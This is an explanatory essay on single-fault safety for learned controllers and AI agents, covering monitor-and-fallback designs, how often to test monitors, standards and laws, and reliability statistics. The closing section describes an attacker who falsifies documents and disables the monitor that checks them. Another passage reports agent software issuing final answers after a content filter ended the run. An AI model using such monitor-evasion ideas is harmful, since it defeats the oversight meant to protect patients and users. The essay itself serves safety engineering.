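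All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred in the setup with two fallbacks, when control passed directly to the faster one. The second fallback had improved performance in simulation but added another way to fail on the real robot.

These trials used a conventional main controller. Jäger and colleagues then replaced it with a neural network trained to imitate a human driver, and ran it three times on an urban test track. Excluding activations at the start and end of the track, the fallback took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Three runs are too few to show how often the network would need the fallback.

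### One fault at a time

The tests covered only faults in the main controller, which the design is meant to protect against. A single-fault requirement also covers faults in the monitor, the switch, the fallback and everything they share.

| Single fault | Immediate effect | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller gives a wrong command | Fallback takes over if necessary | A working monitor, switch and fallback |
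| Monitor stops detecting danger | None | Regular tests |
| Monitor raises a false alarm | Fallback takes over unnecessarily | A fallback that is safe to use at any moment |
| Switch sticks on the learned controller | None | Regular tests |
| Switch sticks on the fallback | The machine can't resume its task | A fallback that is safe for as long as repair takes |
| Fallback controller fails | None while it is idle | Regular tests |
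| Shared sensor gives a false reading | Controller and monitor both act on it | A separate sensor for the monitor |
| Shared chip or power supply fails | Controller, monitor and fallback all stop | Brakes or valves that move to a safe position without power |

Jäger and colleagues' robot is vulnerable to the shared-sensor fault because its controllers and monitor all use the same estimate of its position. If that estimate places the robot on its path when it is 2 metres away, the main controller won't steer back and the monitor won't intervene. *Synergistic Simplex* excludes this case by assuming that all sensors work, and it also assumes that the brakes work.

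*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) puts the neural network, the monitor and the fallback on one chip to save space, weight and power. A supervising program called a hypervisor separates the network's software from the safety functions and reserves memory and processors for each, so that a software crash or cyberattack on the network's side can't spread. The monitor can also switch to the fallback if the network answers too late, which is a risk because running times on graphics processors vary. But the hypervisor can't protect against a failure of the chip itself. Using separate computers with separate power supplies would remove that common cause of failure.

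The network and its fallback can also share a software fault. *GURU* cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which systematic software faults were the main common-cause concern. A verified fallback loses some of its value if it relies on the same unverified software library as the network.

### How often to test the monitor

A learned controller makes errors even when nothing is broken, so if its monitor fails silently, that single fault can be enough to cause an accident. The same is true of the pump's dosing network and its limiter.

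Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once per 100 operating hours on average, and a working monitor always catches these errors. The monitor fails silently once per 100,000 hours on average. If nobody tests the monitor, the controller's next dangerous error after the failure causes an accident, typically within a few days of continuous operation.

Now suppose staff test the monitor every T hours and repair it at once if necessary. The failure is equally likely to occur at any point between two tests. If a is T divided by 100, the chance that a dangerous error occurs before the next test is

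1 − (1 − e^(−a)) / a.

| Time between tests | Chance that a monitor failure leads to an accident | Average operating time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 100% | 100,000 hours |
| 30 days | 86% | 116,000 hours |
| 7 days | 52% | 194,000 hours |
| 1 day | 11% | 900,000 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 20 million hours |

Monthly testing prevents only about one accident in seven, even though the monitor works for 11 years on average. The test interval has to be short compared with the time between the controller's dangerous errors. If a better model made such errors only once per 1,000 hours, testing every ten days would give the same protection as daily testing does here.

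A test also covers only the parts it uses. Feeding the monitor a recorded laser scan of an obstacle checks its software but not the scanner or the brakes. If the test finds a fault, the car must stop relying on the learned controller until somebody repairs the monitor.

### What the system can fall back to

A classifier's simplest fallback is to give no answer. This is safe if someone else can decide in time, such as a radiologist who reads the scan instead. If the hospital leaves unanswered scans in a queue for weeks, the delay may harm a patient as much as a wrong answer would. The system also has to recognize when to withhold an answer, and a classifier's own confidence is a poor guide. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that classifiers often give wrong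 answers with high confidence.

A road vehicle can stop, but stopping has its own risks. In a driving simulation for *Synergistic Simplex* with an obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the learned system hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. When the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the basic safety layer still made an emergency stop in nine runs out of ten. A version that also used the learned system's lane detection often only eased off the throttle, and it finished seven runs.

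The simulated road had no other traffic, so an unnecessary stop caused only a delay. On a motorway, the car behind might not stop. A false alarm could then cause a crash that the learned system alone would have avoided, which would violate even the relative version of the single-fault requirement.

Less drastic fallbacks reduce this problem. In a second simulator, the safety layer reported the missed obstacle to the route planner, and the car changed lanes in time and finished 29 of 39 runs. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system that makes a taxiing aircraft continue, slow down or stop depending on how likely it is to run off the side of the runway. For a pump that maintains a patient's blood pressure, the fallback could be a fixed rate set by a doctor.

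An agent that works on files or accounts can often wait safely before it acts, but stopping it halfway through a task can do harm. Suppose an agent is replacing the password an online shop uses to reach its database. It changes the password in the database first, then in the shop's settings. If a monitor stops it between these steps, the shop can't read its data and customers can't place orders.

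The agent could instead create a second database login, switch the shop to it, check that orders still go through, and only then delete the old login. It could stop after any of these steps and the shop would still work. If a task can't be arranged so that it is safe to stop after every step, an ordinary program needs a record of the task so that it can finish or reverse the work without the agent.

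How reliable that check is depends on what it judges. In *GURU*, learned agents make proposals, and a rules engine decides whether to use them or the result of a validated program, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm. This works where a conventional program can calculate a safe answer. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with agents that propose changes to cloud systems, where the danger is often a valid command that does the wrong thing. Its gate can enforce an approval procedure for every change, but the judgement that a change is right remains probabilistic.

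### What standards and laws require

TR 5469 recommends designing a system to tolerate failures rather than merely improving its AI. It describes three arrangements: a backup that uses no AI, a supervisor that keeps the AI's output within safe limits, and redundant models whose outputs a voter combines. If the monitor itself uses AI, the designer should consider how independent it is of the main model. TR 5469 also warns that limits can be so tight that the system merely reproduces its limiter's behavior. A pump would gain little from a dosing network that was allowed to vary the rate by only 1 percent.

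According to a note in the report, any one of the three arrangements is sufficient. The evidence on shared errors makes this doubtful for a vote among models. The report does suggest using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but simulation can't rule out very rare ones, for the same reason that testing can't.

TR 5469 states that deep neural networks have low vulnerability to soft errors, meaning temporary bit flips. This fits the small average losses in most experiments, but corrupting certain single bits or weights can ruin a language model. TR 5469 suggests injecting faults into individual weights and measuring what fraction of the failures leave the system safe, which supports only a claim about coverage.

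TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, lists part 1 as a project that began in February 2025. Part 2 will give guidance on the same subjects, according to its proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3 will give examples. It was a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

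Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors, and includes a chapter on architectural measures. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

European aviation rules for AI are still in development. EASA published proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, according to a notice from the Czech aviation authority (*Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). They build on the agency's earlier guidance for machine learning. In a 2026 summary, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including robustness tests, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. Ryan reported in September that the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation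 (*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

EASA's proposal responds to the section of the EU's AI Act that contains Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise in the system or in its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require a particular method or specify how many faults a system must survive. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council approved changes to some of the AI rules in June 2026.

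Article 15 does not call for single-fault safety of the network itself, and neither does TR 5469's guidance on architecture, hardware faults and fault models. The stated scope of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns the vehicle, and EASA ties its evidence to the safety assessment of the aircraft. EASA's rule that designers of flight controls must consider any single failure would still apply to an aircraft with a learned controller. A manufacturer could try to meet that rule with an independent monitor and fallback, without proving anything about the network's individual weights.

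## Errors that are learned, with no fault occurring

Single-fault safety assumes that equipment is safe until something in it breaks. The most serious objection to extending the idea to learned models is that a model can cause harm even when no bit, sensor, document or tool is faulty. Suppose the pump's dosing network learned from hospital records that include almost no patients with both severe burns and kidney failure. For such a patient, it commands three times the right dose, and a technician who inspects the pump afterwards finds no fault.

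Learned errors are far more common than hardware faults. The three language models in Huang and colleagues' bit-flip study failed more than half of the programming problems with no fault present, and a flipped bit raised the failure rate by only a few percentage points. Wang and colleagues traced 71 of their 95 failed agent runs to errors in plans, beliefs or other information about the task, and only one to the state of the model or computer.

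Analysts can isolate learned errors by assuming that everything else works. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines an alert in an aircraft's emergency braking system. It assumes a working camera and uncorrupted data, and leaves out errors in the conventional software. The alert can still fail to sound when the crew needs it, or sound when they don't, because the learned detector can be wrong.

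### A fault that lies dormant

The standard vocabulary of dependable computing covers these errors. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the judged or supposed cause of an error, whenever it arose. A flaw introduced during development is a development fault, and it lies dormant until some input activates it. In the pump, the fault is whatever in the weights produces the overdose for burn patients with kidney failure, and it is present from release. The arrival of such a patient activates it, the wrong command is the error, and the overdose is the failure.

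In these terms, "no fault" only means that nothing broke in service. The lack of a written requirement about these patients doesn't rule out a failure, because Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is for. A device can therefore meet its written specification and still fail, in which case the specification contains the fault. ISO's specification for AI in road vehicles uses different terms. It separates malfunctions from "functional insufficiencies" and extends a different existing standard to cover each.

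Counting the faults in a trained network is harder. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault single if one adverse physical event or one harmful human action caused it. They count omissions as actions, so the failure to collect records of burn patients might be a single fault. One could also treat the whole training run as the cause, which would make all the network's learned errors a single fault, or count each neglected kind of patient separately, which would give the pump hundreds of latent faults. However one counts, the errors are present in every pump from the start and nobody can list them in advance. Under the Johner Institute's rule for undetectable faults, the manufacturer has to treat them as the normal condition and keep the pump safe if one more fault occurs.

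### Rigour without a full specification

One reply to the objection is that learned errors are systematic faults, which engineers have long dealt with in ordinary software. According to the technical report TR 5469, only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate a systematic failure. The usual remedy is careful development. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) also classes AI failures as systematic, and argues that methods built for random hardware failures do not uncover the design problems behind systematic ones.

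Careful development of the pump's flow limiter starts with a requirement that the clamp must close when the flow exceeds 20 millilitres an hour. A few lines of program do this, so a reviewer can compare them with the requirement, and a tester can try flows on both sides of the limit. The dosing network has no such requirement, because nobody can write down the right dose for every patient. That is why a network is trained instead, and no group of its weights corresponds to a rule that a reviewer could check. According to TR 5469, developers of such functions rely less on a specification and more on data. A gap in the data has the same effect as a gap in the specification, but it is harder to find because the records don't show which patients are missing.

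Developers cause part of this problem. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that many of them abandoned requirements engineering because they assumed machine learning was an entirely new kind of software engineering. Yet a safety requirement is often much easier to write than a full specification. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer can write this without specifying what a cyclist looks like. The definition of single-fault safety also needs only the hazardous outcomes H and the operating conditions X, not the right output for every input.

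Khlaaf proposes to describe X with an operational design domain, a statement of the conditions under which a system should work properly, as developers of automated vehicles already do. For the pump, this would be a list of patients and drugs. Khlaaf considers the risks of general-purpose models intractable to evaluate because these models have no such boundary. Similarly, ISO/TS 24971-2, a June 2026 specification on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026).

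Even with H and X written down, it is unclear how much careful training proves. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework that guides developers through a structured safety argument covering each stage of machine learning. ISO concedes that it can't give carmakers detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk, and asks for an argument specific to each project. Such work may well expose the missing burn patients before release, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

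*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates how little a good record proves. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the expected chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent takes 998 successes, and the new project has to resemble the old ones. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) still found little hard evidence of how much recommended practices improve the chances of success. Learned errors are correctly classed as systematic faults, but the remedy for such faults was already weak for ordinary software and is weaker for learned models.

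### The whole model as one failing part

The other reply is to treat the whole model as one Byzantine component and require the system to stay out of H whatever the model outputs. The flow limiter made this possible for the pump's network. Treating the model this way makes the definition usable, because a single entry on the fault list then covers gaps in the training data as well as flipped bits and false documents.

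The parts of the system around the model then have to cope with a wrong output and a failure of their own at the same time, which is why the pump may need a second limiter. The wrong outputs may also be very frequent. Suppose a limiter fails to act in one of every 10,000 cases where the patient needs it. If the network gives a dangerous command once a year, an overdose gets through about once in 10,000 years, but if it gives one every hour, an overdose gets through about every 14 months. So a designer who wants to state a probability of harm still needs to know something about the model's error rate. TR 5469 has a separate category for AI that is not part of a safety function but can change how often a safety system has to act.

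The approach fails where the model's judgement is the safety function. Suppose a hospital's model checks head scans for bleeding, and no radiologist looks at the scans it passes. "No bleeding" is the right answer for most patients, but a fatal mistake for a few. A limiter can't tell these cases apart without examining the scan, which is the model's job. The hospital can be safe whatever the model answers only if someone else finds the bleeds.

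A designer can sometimes get around this by checking the model's answers, since some answers are easier to check than to produce. For example, a simple program can confirm that a proposed flight route avoids closed airspace even if it could never have planned the route. The hospital could instead have radiologists read every scan and let the model choose only the order. In the worst case, the model would put the bleeding patients last, so the hospital would also need a maximum waiting time, say 30 minutes, that the model can't extend. Neither solution works for a pedestrian detector with no independent sensor to check it, so the case for its safety has to rest on how rarely it errs.

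### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. If np equals 3, this chance is about 5 percent. So when n trials all succeed, 3/n is an approximate upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence. To claim with that confidence that p is at most one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4.7 million in total.

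Aviation requires much higher reliability. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 10,000 is 9 percent.

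Such demands can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability at this level.

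However, no single numerical limit applies to every system, and Littlewood and Strigini object to being credited with one. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs slowly but runs fast. The pump's network is such a system, since it gives only 60 commands an hour. Showing that it gives at most one dangerous command per billion hours takes 180 billion trials, which 100 processors can run in three weeks if each trial takes a thousandth of a second. An agent is much harder to test. If one task costs a dollar to run, three million trials cost three million dollars, and a company whose agents perform 100 million tasks a day could still expect up to 100 failures in that time.

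When simulation can supply enough trials, the remaining doubt is about the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini single out the test oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is right. For the pump, the simulated patients must occur in realistic proportions and the oracle must have the right dose for each. If the simulation's designers overlooked burn patients with kidney failure, who were also missing from the training data, the network can pass all 180 billion trials. If another language model grades the answers, it may make the same errors as the model under test. The trials must also be independent. An hour of video at ten frames a second contains 36,000 pictures, but perhaps only a few dozen different traffic situations.

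### Operating history and updates

If 10,000 pumps treat real patients for a year without an overdose, the upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.0003 overdoses per pump per year. This is the same limit that IEC's imaginary manufacturer accepted for burns. But the evidence comes only after patients have been exposed to the risk, and it counts only if someone would have noticed an overdose. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could enter service under less strict requirements, provided everyone treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk.

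Rare errors can stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. One user would probably never encounter such a fault, but across 10,000 copies it would cause an error about twice a year. They also mention the Bell system's telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

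An update weakens the claim because the evidence concerns the old version, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero. Avižienis and colleagues count every modification in service as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development, so an update can introduce new development faults. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. A programmer who changes three lines can argue that the rest of the program works as before, but retraining can change every weight, so adding burn patients to the training data might alter the dose for children.

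The manufacturer can recover some of the evidence by running the new network on recorded inputs. The 10,000 pumps gave about five billion commands in their year of service. If the new network gives a different dose in only 2,000 of those cases, doctors can review them all. This works less well for an agent, because a different first action can lead to a situation that the old records don't contain.

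A change of environment has the same effect as an update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a result from one environment to another. The pump's record with adults is little evidence of how reliable it will be with newborn babies. An agent's environment changes whenever someone rearranges a web page or a supplier modifies a tool.

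### Functions without boundaries

In most hardware, each part has its own job, but a network's functions share weights and neurons. The same weights help set doses for adults and for children, and Llama-7B's single "super weight" matters for text on any subject. TR 5469 lists the "non-separability of particular system behaviour" as a verification problem. An engineer therefore can't certify the part that handles drug allergies and keep it unchanged while replacing another part, or calculate the network's reliability from the reliability of its functions.

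The best reply is that engineers choose where to draw the boundaries between components. Avižienis and colleagues treat a component as atomic if nobody can discern its inner structure or if that structure is of no interest. A whole model can therefore be one component, but the evidence for its reliability must then come from testing it as a whole. Engineers can also create boundaries by using several small models, each with its own weights. One model might estimate blood pressure from the sensors and pass a single number to another that sets the dose, so that each can be tested separately.

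*Unsafe at any AUC* points out that testing parts separately doesn't settle how they interact. The paper also describes an incident in which data for a popular security scanner stopped computers around the world until somebody restarted them, disrupting transport and financial markets. Stopping may be a safe state for one computer but not for thousands at once.

When an agent fails, people can even blame the model for something the surrounding software did. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one agent system, the model provider's content filter had ended the run. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, and the people who labelled the failures blamed an agent every time.

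### An adversary who chooses the fault

The 3/n bound assumes that inputs in service arrive by chance, in the same proportions as in the test, but an attacker can choose them. Avižienis and colleagues explain that an attack succeeds only if the system already contains a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets the attack do harm. A dormant learned error can be such a vulnerability. Suppose a model accepts a billion different inputs, all equally likely, and has passed three million random trials. The bound still allows up to 1,000 harmful inputs. An attacker who finds just one of these can use it every time, even though ordinary users will rarely meet any of them.

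Unlike a claim about coverage or probability, the strict definition already covers an attacker who can cause one listed fault. A proof about bit flips, a vote with a large enough lead and a working flow limiter all hold even when someone deliberately picks the worst case. Such attacks could also be treated as a matter of security, which Khlaaf defines as protecting the system from hostile surroundings, whereas safety protects the surroundings from the system. This distinction helps specialists divide the work, but it doesn't change the overdose the patient receives.

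Designers can consider only one fault at a time because two independent faults rarely coincide by chance, but an attacker can falsify a document and disable the monitor that checks it at the same time. The idea that one harmful human action counts as a single fault suggests grouping together everything that one person or one stolen password can change, much as a designer groups everything that depends on one power supply. Ten documents that the same person can edit then count as one component, and a vote among them gives no protection against that person. The monitor needs a password that doesn't also open the documents.
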